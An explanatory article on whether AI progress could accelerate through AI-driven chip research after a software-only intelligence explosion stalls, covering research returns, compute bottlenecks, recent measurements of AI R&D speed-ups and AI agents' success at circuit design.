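# Could AI progress still become very fast through better chips after a software-only intelligence explosion fizzles?

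## What is an AI-technology intelligence explosion, and how does it differ from a software-only one?

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve AI, making capabilities rise far faster than they did under human research. Most writing on the idea concerns a software explosion, in which AI systems devise better training methods, those methods produce more capable AI systems, and the cycle repeats on the same stock of computer chips.

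The software cycle might stall because better algorithms become too hard to find, or because testing them takes more chips than the developers have. AI progress could still speed up later, because AI can also do research on chips. Better chips make AI more capable, and more capable AI does more and better chip research, so progress that looks modest for years could in principle become very fast. An explosion that needs AI-driven gains in both software and chip technology is an AI-technology explosion.

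Neither kind of intelligence explosion has happened. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) judge that automated AI research has not yet raised productivity enough to set off a software explosion, though they think the newest systems are probably getting close.

### Good's argument

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic version of the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better one, which could design a still better one. He concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

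Good's machines were hardware as much as programs. Three years earlier, Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, had imagined teaching a machine its own construction and asking it to design "a far more economical and larger machine". An "explosive" development, in a note to the same essay, is one far faster than any science has ever seen. (Good's guess for the date was 1978.)

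In 1985, Ray Solomonoff published a toy model of the hardware version, which Ord (2026) recounts in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Solomonoff supposed that AI supplies all the labour behind Moore's Law, the long-running trend of regular doublings in computing speed. Each doubling also doubles the speed of the digital researchers, so if the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year and the one after that six months. Most of the present disagreement is about what the model omits. Ord finds it instructive but notes that past doublings needed ever more researchers and capital, that physics sets a limit somewhere, and that a new generation of chips takes time to make.

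They also expose a gap in Good's original argument. Even if a machine can design a better machine, the improvement may be too small or take too long for progress to speed up.

### Three loops, three explosions

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) splits Good's single loop into three. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, training data and the techniques developers apply after a model's main training. In the chip technology loop, AI improves the quality of chips by doing the research and design work that engineers now do at Nvidia (which designs AI chips), TSMC (which manufactures them) and ASML (which builds the machines that print their circuits). In the chip production loop, AI and robots increase the quantity of chips by mining the materials and by building and running the chip factories (fabs).

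Better chips improve AI even if the software stays the same. Developers can use them to train a more capable model or to run more copies of an existing one, which is like hiring more researchers. To compare these gains with gains from software, people in the field use a measure called effective compute. *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, a set of slides on an earlier model of the transition, defines it as computing power multiplied by the quality of the algorithms that use it. If a developer gets ten times the computing power and makes its software ten times as efficient, its effective compute rises a hundredfold, or by two orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Davidson and his co-authors estimate that a jump in capability as large as the one from OpenAI's GPT-3 to GPT-4 has recently required three orders of magnitude more effective compute.

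Out of the three loops they build three explosions:

| | Software explosion | AI-technology explosion | Full-stack explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| What AI improves | Algorithms, data, training methods | Software and chip technology | Software, chip technology and chip production |
| Where the chips come from | The existing stock | Fabs that people still build | Fabs that AI and robots build and supply |
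| Longest typical delay | About three months, to train a new model | Many months, to bring new technology into fabs and print a stock of chips | Years, to build new fabs |

Davidson and colleagues expect the loops to start in the order of the columns. Software research happens entirely on computers, and AI companies can learn from their own staff and records. Chip research covers more varied tasks, and much of the skill passes from master to apprentice inside firms that do not build AI. Its results are also harder to check automatically because the experiments are physical. This fits poorly with the paper's definitions, which count chip technology as purely cognitive work. A chip design is a file, but testing a new manufacturing process still requires running wafers through a machine.

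Better chips can also restart a software feedback loop that has run out of improvements, because new chip designs and more computing power allow for software that would have been useless before. An AI-technology explosion after a fizzle would therefore include a second round of software progress as well as better chips.

Davidson and colleagues call the AI-technology explosion less sudden than the software explosion, even though adding a chip loop to a software loop can only speed things up. They are comparing two possible worlds, one where software improvements are enough for an explosion, which can then happen within a few training runs, and another where software falls short and an explosion has to wait for chips.

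The paper's definition of an explosion includes no minimum speed, but Chan and colleagues loosely define one as packing years of advances into months or less. By that standard, an AI-technology explosion that began slowly would count as an explosion only in its later stages.

### When a loop accelerates

Whether a loop closes Good's gap depends on the returns to research, or r, which is the number of times output doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), a note from the research group where Davidson works, explains r with a simple system whose growth rate can change as it gets bigger. At the start, 200 units of input yield 20 units of output. A tenth of that output, 2 units, goes back in as new input, so input grows by 1% per period.

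| Input so far | Output and growth if r = 0.5 | Output and growth if r = 1 | Output and growth if r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20, growing 1% | 20, growing 1% | 20, growing 1% |
| 400 | 28, growing 0.7% | 40, growing 1% | 80, growing 2% |
| 800 | 40, growing 0.5% | 80, growing 1% | 320, growing 4% |

At r = 1, the system grows at a steady percentage rate, which is exponential growth. Above 1, the percentage rate keeps rising, so growth is super-exponential. Below 1, the system keeps growing, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

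The same arithmetic applies to AI research. Let R be all the research done so far and A the level of the technology, with A proportional to R^r. Once AI does all the research, and the number of AI researchers that the chips can run is proportional to A, the research done each month is too. R's percentage growth rate is then proportional to R^r / R, or R^(r−1), which rises over time only if r is above 1. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* derives the same threshold for software on a constant stock of chips, and notes that above it the model reaches infinity at a finite date, which is called singular growth. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity; they expect the model to stop fitting before then.

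Chan and colleagues use estimates of about 1.4 for software's r to calculate that each doubling of software quality would take about 76% as long as the last, a small reduction that compounds over successive doublings.

The value of r also changes over time. As a technology nears its physical limits, further research yields smaller improvements, r falls below 1, and acceleration ends. Forethought therefore treats accelerating growth as one part of an S-shaped curve. Its historical example is human population, which took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million. Later doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years, but the doubling time did not keep shrinking to zero.

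For these reasons, Forethought estimates a roughly 50% chance that the software loop could sustain acceleration by itself, and about a 75% chance that the software and chip technology loops could do so together. These are rough judgements that leave aside human obstacles such as regulation.

### Five meanings of "fast"

Arguments about whether AI progress will be fast often go wrong because "fast" can mean several things. Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025) distinguishes five of them.

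Suddenness is how long the handover from human to AI research takes. Forethought measures this from when 1% more AI labour speeds up progress a tenth as much as 1% more human labour does, to when it speeds up progress nine tenths as much. These cut-offs are arbitrary, and the handover could take anywhere from months to decades.

The initial speed-up is how much faster progress is just after the handover than just before it. Estimates for software range from 2 to 20 times, and Forethought calls them very speculative. For chips, Forethought reports specialists' view that an AI chip designer working at 100 times human speed might make hardware progress 2 to 4 times as fast over the first year.

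Acceleration is the matter of r: whether progress, after that first step up, goes on getting faster.

Peak speed is the highest growth rate that AI progress reaches. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, and at that rate a thousandfold increase takes three years. If it doubled every day, the same increase would take ten days.

The plateau is the level at which progress stops. Davidson and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that better software could raise effective compute 13 orders of magnitude above today's level before reaching the plateau, and that better chip technology could add 6 more.

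A process can have low suddenness and little initial speed-up and still reach an extreme peak. Suppose that AI takes over chip research and the first doubling of chip performance takes two years, as in Solomonoff's model, but each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, rather than half as long. After nearly five years, chips would be eight times as good as at the start, which would not seem alarming. But while the first thousandfold improvement would take almost eight years, the second would take only six months.

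That result depends on two assumptions. The first is that fabs can produce and ship new generations of chips in less than a week, since the last of the twenty doublings would take four days. If no doubling can take less than six months, the second thousandfold increase takes five years. The second assumption is that r stays high right up to the limit, since twenty doublings come to six orders of magnitude, which is all the room for improvement that Davidson and colleagues estimate for chip technology. Progress could therefore still become very fast after a slow start, but manufacturing delays and nearby physical limits can each make the peak much slower.

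Ord describes a similar trajectory but reaches it by a different argument. Progress begins at the steady percentage rate of human research, then speeds up as AI shortens the generation time, which is how long one trip around the loop takes. Once that time can shrink no further, progress settles into a new and much faster steady rate, and eventually it levels off. The acceleration therefore ends because of a practical limit on generation time, well before any limit on intelligence matters.

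The older terms "slow" and "fast" takeoff obscured these distinctions. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* calls "slow takeoff" a misnomer because progress can be continuous and still very fast, just as the face of Mount Everest is continuous but too steep to ski down safely. In the early Davidson forecast it discusses, AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs to all of them in about three years.

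### Two kinds of fizzle and three scenarios

A software explosion can fizzle in two ways. First, r may be below 1 from the start. Progress may speed up once when AI takes over the research, but each further doubling then takes longer than the last. Second, r may start above 1, so that progress accelerates for a while, but then drop below 1 when the gains are still well short of a transformation.

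What we can infer about chips from a failed software explosion depends on why it failed. If developers ran out of better algorithms, the failure has little bearing on chip research, which draws on different ideas. If they ran short of computing power for experiments, better chips would help. But the explosion might also fizzle because extra intelligence does little for research once people have hit obstacles that thinking cannot remove. Forethought points out that this would weaken every feedback loop at once, including the one through better chips.

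Davidson and colleagues sketch three scenarios for how events might unfold. In the gradual one, there is no software explosion. The AI-technology and full-stack explosions begin slowly, and progress becomes very fast only later.

In the bumpy scenario, a software explosion starts but slows after about three orders of magnitude of effective compute. By the paper's conversion, that equals one more jump the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which is a large gain but not enough to produce machines that could rebuild the chip industry in a few months. Further progress then has to come through chips. It starts slowly, because fabs and research cycles still run on roughly their old timetable, but eventually becomes extremely fast. There would be a surge, then a lull, then a second rise that goes much further than the first. This is the scenario in which very fast progress follows a fizzle. The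 lull would be dangerous to misread, because for some years it would look as if rapid progress had ended for good.

In the rapid scenario, the software explosion covers six orders of magnitude or more within months. The resulting AI is good enough to cut the delays in chip research and production, so the later explosions begin before the software explosion has noticeably slowed.

The bumpy and rapid scenarios differ mainly in how much software improves before progress slows. By the paper's figures, the gap is about a factor of a thousand in effective compute. That is much smaller than the uncertainty in its estimate of where software levels off, so a forecaster could hardly tell in advance which scenario to expect.

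Davidson and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the gradual and bumpy scenarios, in which significantly superhuman AI arrives "only after long delays and industrial expansion", had received relatively little strategic thought. Later work has only partly addressed this gap. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models feedback between several fields of research at once. But Chan and colleagues, writing for policymakers the same year, focus on software because its feedback loop is faster, and add only that AI-driven hardware gains could make an explosion "all the more likely".

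## Why might a software-only explosion fizzle, and what would it leave behind?

A fizzle is still only a hypothesis. The case for it is based on estimates of how software progress depends on research effort, models built from those estimates, and a few recent measurements from inside the leading AI companies.

The software loop can fail for several reasons. Improvements may become too hard to find. The AI researchers may have too few chips to test their ideas, or the work may be hard to split among more researchers. Each new model may take months to train, and software may get close to the best possible.

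### Improvements that get harder to find

In computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, keeping up the same rate of progress has taken more and more researchers, because the easy discoveries came first. Software has the same problem, so the loop can accelerate only if r is above 1.

Past data give a rough estimate of r. Over a period of steady growth, it equals the number of times software efficiency doubled divided by the number of times research effort doubled. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used this method in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), measuring efficiency by the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance. For training image recognition systems, efficiency doubled every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. For translation it doubled every 4 to 6 months, and for the video game Dota every 25 days. For training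 language models, the best estimate was 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14. The cost of running language models halved faster, about every 3.6 months, but part of that came from cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. Forethought settled on a doubling time of 6 months for both training and running efficiency, and concluded that software had probably improved faster than research effort had grown.

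At two doublings a year, r is above 1 if the research workforce grows less than fourfold a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that staff at the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year, which would put r between about 1.3 and 2.

Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, reached similar figures with a more formal method. Their central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9 across computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Chan and colleagues give the 90% intervals, which are much wider, at 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. Only the last lies wholly above 1. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed at the average of the central estimates and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half. Ho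 and Whitfill warn that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise.

One weakness probably makes the estimates of r too high for a fixed stock of chips. Computing power grew quickly over the same years, so some of the progress credited to researchers came from chips. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives large gains only at high computing power. Other weaknesses bias the estimates downward. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training. They also treat a more capable AI researcher as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones, although one brilliant researcher may achieve things that no number of mediocre ones could.

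The estimated return depends as much on which inputs are counted as on the data. Cunningham and colleagues count both chips and people as research effort, and take software efficiency and research effort to have each tripled every year, which gives a return of exactly 1. So the historical evidence makes acceleration plausible, but it cannot show which side of the threshold software is on.

### Too few chips for experiments

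A developer can copy an AI researcher almost for free, but each copy needs chips to test its ideas. In 2024, about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing power went to experiments and 10% to final training runs, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If the number of researchers grows a thousandfold while the number of chips stays the same, each researcher has a thousandth as much computing power.

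How much this matters depends on whether more thought can make up for fewer experiments. Economists often describe such trade-offs with a formula in which a number, ρ, sets how easily one input can replace another. If L is research labour and K is computing power, each measured relative to today and given equal weight, then effective research is (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ). When ρ is negative, a shortage of either input limits effective research.

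*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* works through the case of ρ = −0.2, in which even an unlimited supply of extremely capable AI researchers would speed up software progress only about 30 times. As research labor L grows without limit, L^ρ approaches zero, which leaves output at (½)^(−5), or 32, times today's level. Progress would be dramatically faster at first, but it would slow down again because research effort would have stopped growing while improvements kept getting harder to find.

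In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well labour replaces computing power, using changes in their relative price. Their result depended on how much computing power they assumed a useful experiment needs. If that amount stays the same as models grow, labour can replace chips and a software explosion remains possible. If it has to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, labour cannot replace chips and the explosion fails. Chan and colleagues think it is unclear which assumption is right.

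A software-only explosion might fizzle because researchers lack the computing power to run enough experiments. Josephson argues in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the algorithms that most improve large models also take the most computing power to find and validate. But developers already predict the behaviour of large models from very small ones, which take less computing power to train. AI researchers interviewed for the *AI 2027* forecast thought they would make progress only 40% more slowly with a tenth of their computing power.

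Forethought suggests that better algorithms could solve this problem by reducing the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. Chan and colleagues reply that better algorithms make experiments and full training runs more efficient in the same proportion. If a test is informative only when it is, for example, at least a hundredth the size of a full run, more efficient algorithms alone do not help.

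A harsher possibility is that new algorithms are useless until enough chips exist to exploit them. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula in which capability is T multiplied by the smaller of A and T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power used for training. Suppose both start at 10, so that capability is 100. If AI researchers then raise A to 1,000, capability stays at 100. The new algorithms add nothing until T rises.

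They also suggest, more hopefully, that developers may have found algorithms that favour large scale because they expected to have ever more chips, and that they would look for different algorithms if the stock of chips were fixed. This fits the experience of the start-up Magic, which lacked its rivals' huge chip clusters and so worked on efficiency. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes how it matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, with about a fiftieth of the computing power, for about half a million dollars. A gain of that size from a company short of chips is evidence that large software improvements remain and that finding them does not always take an enormous cluster. The result covers only the first stage of training, though, and one success cannot show how long such gains will continue.

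### Work that nobody can split or hurry

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) finds it implausible that adding researchers could speed up progress without limit, as the usual models of research assume. He imagines engineers trying to double the productivity of a factory that makes robots. However many engineers there are, they could not do it in ten minutes, because they would have to identify possible improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds.

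AI research has two limits of this kind. First, an experiment consists partly of computations that must run in sequence, because each needs the result of the last. More chips allow more sequences to run at once, but only faster chips or better methods can shorten a single sequence. Second, researchers have to avoid repeating one another's work. Copies of one AI system tend to share the same blind spots, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. AI systems doing research do have advantages in teamwork, since a new copy doesn't need years of education and can read every colleague's notes. Those advantages could produce a large one-time increase in how many can usefully work together, but that number would still be finite.

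The outcome then depends on how fast the tools for dividing up research improve. If they keep pace with the number of AI researchers, the standard prediction holds. If they improve more slowly than the number of researchers but faster than the technology itself, an explosion still happens, but it is slower. If they improve more slowly than the technology, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it keep rising. Researchers have hardly begun to measure which case applies.

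One early experiment points to a low limit on software improvements, at least for the AI agents of mid-2026. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, had agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train quickly. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their performance levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Spending on human programmers kept producing gains for longer, at roughly $2,500 for each 1% increase in speed. However, the agents' curve comes from a single run on one small task, and newer agents may find harder improvements.

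Training time is another limit. A large training run can take three months or more, so even a lab with brilliant AI researchers could wait that long for its next model. In the meantime, it could improve the existing model with further training and better tools, and it could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. If software becomes four times as efficient, the developer can halve the length of the run and still double its effective compute. Long training runs are therefore more likely to slow an explosion than to stop it, though nobody knows how much these workarounds can help.

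### The ceiling, and a simulation of the whole loop

A ceiling on efficiency would end any software explosion, but parts of the software may reach their limits long before the whole does. If the basic routines that run on a chip already use half its capacity, perfecting them can at most double their speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where it can check its own results quickly, which could produce what they call a growth spurt. Suppose training requires two processes that each take half the computing power. If AI improves one until it needs almost no computing power but cannot improve the other, total efficiency roughly doubles and then stops rising. Before it stops, people inside the company might not be able to tell the growth spurt from the start of an explosion.

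Any estimate of the distance to the overall ceiling is guesswork. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden estimate that the first AI able to automate AI research would learn about 10,000 times less efficiently than a human. Better data and learning methods might raise efficiency well beyond the human level. Davidson and Houlden put the ceiling 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above that first system, and call this a "massive remaining uncertainty".

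They then simulate the loop on a fixed stock of chips. The simulation begins when a developer can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, so that research labour rises 900-fold. It draws three quantities at random from wide ranges:

| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| First speed-up of software progress | 2 to 32 times, median 8 |
| Returns to research (r) at the start | 0.4 to 3.6, median 1.2 |
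| Distance to the ceiling | 6 to 16 orders of magnitude |

Each time software doubles in quality, r falls by a fixed amount, reaching zero at the ceiling. In about 60% of the runs, AI makes more than three years' worth of progress within one year, and in about 20% it makes more than ten years' worth. A year's worth here means a year of progress at the recent pace from chips and software together, so three years' worth equals about six years' worth of software progress.

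These results depend heavily on the first speed-up. When r starts at 1.2 and falls steadily to zero, it drops below 1 after only a sixth of the doublings. If the ceiling is ten orders of magnitude away, acceleration ends after five or six doublings, when software is less than 50 times as efficient as at the start. Progress then stays fast for a good while because it began fast, but each doubling takes longer than the last. A typical run therefore starts with a large jump in speed, accelerates briefly and then slows down over a long period.

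The simulation also assumes that labour can replace computing power fairly well. It sets ρ to zero in the formula above, which means that enough AI labour can produce any speed of progress. A value of −0.2 would lower the odds of a long explosion. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who have argued that computing power imposes strong limits, doubt that a software explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude. But Forethought also leaves out growth in the stock of chips, which would probably continue in reality, so its results are too cautious. The 60% is best read as the odds of a burst of progress once AI research is fully automated. The other 40% or so of the runs cover much of what people mean by a fizzle.

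### Where the loop stood in late 2026

By the autumn of 2026, researchers had data on AI's role in real research and development, as well as history and simulation. Chan and colleagues report that the share of this work at Anthropic that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. It is still unclear whether that much help is enough for the loop to sustain itself.

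Cunningham and colleagues reduce this to something a company could measure, which is how much more research gets done when AI becomes one point more capable. Their points come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many tests into a single score. Claude Opus 4.8, for instance, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. A software explosion requires at least what they call a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI can speed up AI progress without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs.

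In the model, the software feedback loop sustains itself only if the product of three quantities exceeds 1. The first is the return to research effort, estimated at 1. The second is the capability gained from better software, which is about 6.5 points each time software efficiency is multiplied by e (about 2.7). The third, which is unknown, is the proportional increase in research effort from each point of capability. It would need to be at least about 15%, since 1 × 6.5 × 0.15 is about 1.

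The estimate of the current figure starts from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, and AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and in a spring 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain.

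The 9% is probably too high as an average, since people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. A separate METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain over 16 points would be only about 4% per point. But the latest points are probably worth more than the first, which an average doesn't show.

The 15% is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate in which software efficiency rises tenfold a year rather than threefold. If research effort still only tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and the loop would already be over it on the engineers' figures. Research effort has probably grown faster than that lately, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power that goes to AI coding rose a hundredfold in six months. The calibration therefore favours the view that the loop was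 not yet self-sustaining, but it doesn't show that the loop was far from the threshold.

METR then spent mid-August to late October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the findings. Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

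The estimate of a doubling is uncertain, since different ways of analysing the tests give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Including models from other companies lowers it to 1.4. Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

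A doubled pace of research is compatible with a loop that cannot sustain itself. Anthropic's staff and chips were also growing, and AI can double the speed of research once without doubling it again. The finding hardest to reconcile with the fizzle hypothesis is that METR has seen no strong diminishing returns so far, as *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) stresses.

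A second set of measurements came from OpenAI, which in November published the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

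That sudden fall looks like a feedback loop gathering speed, but it could also come from a backlog of human ideas and unused computing power. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. OpenAI's president described the model behind the bend in the curve as two years of research coming to fruition at once. A backlog would run out, so the curve should flatten during 2027, while a strengthening feedback loop should keep it steep.

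Even then, the pretraining loss curve would leave out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn by trial and error to solve problems and write code (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, yet their capability scores were 127 and 149 (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). A flat loss curve would therefore not prove a fizzle, because progress could have moved to the later stage. OpenAI's chief scientist expects the opposite of a fizzle and thinks AI could help produce a burst of new training algorithms as early as 2027.

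### What a fizzle would leave behind

If AI takes over software research and the explosion then fizzles, the AI researchers would still be there. Chan and colleagues estimate how many there could be from the amount of text that a company's chips can generate. OpenAI alone can produce about ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and an AI system uses about 500,000 tokens on a research task that would take a person a working day. That is equivalent to 20 million human researchers, though the true number could be about ten times higher or lower. The estimate assumes expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's systems.

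While software is improving quickly, developers have good reason to keep this workforce on software, where results come back in days or weeks. After a fizzle, another million AI researchers would add little to software progress, so a developer would lose little by moving them to work on chips. Even one per cent of the capacity in that estimate would equal 200,000 researchers.

How capable the remaining AIs would be depends on how far software had advanced. Forethought describes one possible outcome of a millionfold rise in effective compute, in which a workforce of 30,000 expert-level AIs thinking 30 times as fast as people becomes 30 million AIs thinking 120 times as fast and far more able than the best human experts. A fizzle would stop well short of that. If software research stalled because some of its tasks resisted automation, the AI workforce would also have gaps in its abilities.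 It might be very good at problems with quick, clear answers but no better than people at messier ones. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration is more likely to begin with this kind of uneven ability. Such a workforce would be more useful for the parts of chip research that a computer can check than for those that need a laboratory.

Meanwhile, people would go on making chips. The world's stock of AI computing power has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year, so software research would not stay on a fixed stock for long. Whether new chips would get software moving again depends on why it stopped:

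| Why software stalled | What better chips would do for software |
|---|---|
| Improvements became too hard to find | Run more AI researchers, who find some of the harder improvements |
| Too few chips for experiments | Allow more and larger experiments, and make shelved algorithms useful |
| Work was hard to split up | Shorten each chain of computations, if the chips are faster and not just more numerous; coordination stays as hard |
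| Training took too long | Shorten the runs |
| Software reached its ceiling | Nothing |

Suppose that software's r is 0.7, too low for the software loop to accelerate by itself, and that chips become ten times as good. Developers can then run ten times as many AI researchers. Once total research to date has grown tenfold, software is about five times as efficient (10^0.7), and effective compute has risen fiftyfold. Better chips would thus partly revive software progress, and the chip and software loops together might accelerate even though software alone could not. The revival could be stronger if developers already had algorithms that needed more computing power to be useful. In the extreme formula with A at 1,000 and T at 10, a tenfold increase in T multiplies capability by a hundred.

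Once software reaches its ceiling, the same tenfold improvement in chips raises effective compute only tenfold. AI could still get better, and its researchers could still work on chips, but the chip loop would have to accelerate without further software gains.

The two kinds of fizzle would look similar at first, since software efficiency would stop improving much in either. New chips would help to distinguish them. If software research sped up again when developers gave it more computing power, the cause was weak returns or a shortage of chips. If it did not, software might be at its ceiling, although that ceiling could apply to only one approach to AI, with a different approach still to be found.

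## How much of the research behind better chips can AI do?

If a software-only intelligence explosion fizzled, a large AI workforce could restart progress through chips only if it were good at chip research. Designing a chip is mostly work on code and computer models, and AI agents already do some of it. Improving how factories make chips also takes physical experiments, which extra thinking speeds up less directly.

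### How a better chip comes about

A chip begins as an architecture, a plan for how much computing power and memory it will have and how data will move between them. Engineers then describe the circuits in register-transfer level (RTL) code, which sets out what the chip computes and stores on each tick of its clock. Other engineers verify the code by testing whether it does what the plan requires. Design software turns the code into logic gates, and physical designers decide where the components and wires will go. The design phase ends with tape-out, when the team sends the finished layout to the fab.

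Other companies do the research that makes the printed circuits smaller and more efficient. Chipmakers such as TSMC develop the manufacturing process, the long series of steps that builds transistors and wires on a silicon wafer. ASML develops the lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns with light. Materials scientists look for better substances for transistors, wires and light-sensitive coatings.

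| Stage | Who does it | Share done on a computer | When an improvement reaches chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Nvidia, Google, OpenAI and other designers | Nearly all | With the next design |
| Circuit design and verification | The same firms and partners such as Broadcom | Nearly all | With the next design |
| Physical layout | The same firms and partners | Nearly all | With the next design |
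| Manufacturing process | TSMC, Samsung, Intel | Part; the tests need wafers | Once fabs adopt the new process |
| Lithography machines | ASML and its suppliers | Part; the prototypes are physical | Once ASML builds the machines and fabs install them |
| Materials | Universities, chemical firms, chipmakers | Part; the tests need samples | Sometimes after many years |

Davidson and colleagues point out that fabs can often start printing a new chip design immediately, but have to install a better lithography machine before they can use it. They therefore expect anyone who wants fast gains from chips to start with design.

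Most of the effort in chip design goes into writing circuits (RTL design) and checking them (verification). Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), a Chinese industry overview written from an investor's point of view, reports that these two tasks can take 12 to 14 months of a roughly two-year design cycle. It also cites an estimate by the start-up ChipAgents that verification takes about 60% of engineering time and RTL design about 25%. ChipAgents sells software for both tasks, so it has a commercial reason to present them as large.

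### Writing and checking circuits

AI agents can now write working circuits, though not reliably. In *AIChipBench*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) had four coding agents design hardware to run small language models. The agents were built on leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and could simulate and test their designs as they worked. The researchers then graded the finished designs on test cases the agents had never seen.

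| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Adapt a working design to a new language model | 48% to 79%, depending on the model |
| Build a full-size design from little more than a list of its inputs and outputs | 26% to 40%, depending on the model |
| Make a correct design at least 5% faster with at most 2% more area | 37% |

Across all the building tasks, each accepted design took between 24 and 31 hours of agent time, including failed attempts. Many of the failures came from errors that did not show up immediately. For example, if a memory saves a result before the next part of the circuit is ready to take it, and that part is busy for a few clock cycles, the memory may save the same result twice. The language model's current word still comes out right, and the mistake only shows up several words later.

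Such errors also got past the graders. When Wang and colleagues retested 69 accepted designs under new conditions, 45 failed at least once, even though the designs handled 96% of the new test sequences correctly. Unlike a software company, a chip company can't release a flawed design and fix it later, because it can't edit a circuit that a fab has already printed. According to Huxiu, a single design error can delay a chip by months and require another tape-out that costs more than ten million dollars.

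Better debugging information roughly doubled the agents' success rate, from 38% when the tests showed only that an output was wrong to 77% when they also showed the first wrong value in the circuit's memory. The models were the same in both cases, so chip companies could get much more out of existing AI by improving its tools.

These tasks are easier than real chip design in one important way, because the agents had an exact reference for every right answer. Engineers designing a new chip have to work out the right answer. But limits on time and computing held the agents back. On the longest version of one task, a 50% larger budget raised the success rate from 40% to 59%.

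The agents' successful optimisations made the circuits 12% to 17% faster at the median. But the starting designs had room for improvement, since Wang and colleagues also report optimised versions of two of them that ran about 12% faster. People had written only one of the four starting designs by hand, while AI had drafted parts of two others and most of the fourth. So the result does not show that agents could speed up a chip that Nvidia's engineers had already tuned. The circuits also ran on FPGAs, chips that users can rewire after manufacture but that are much slower than custom chips.

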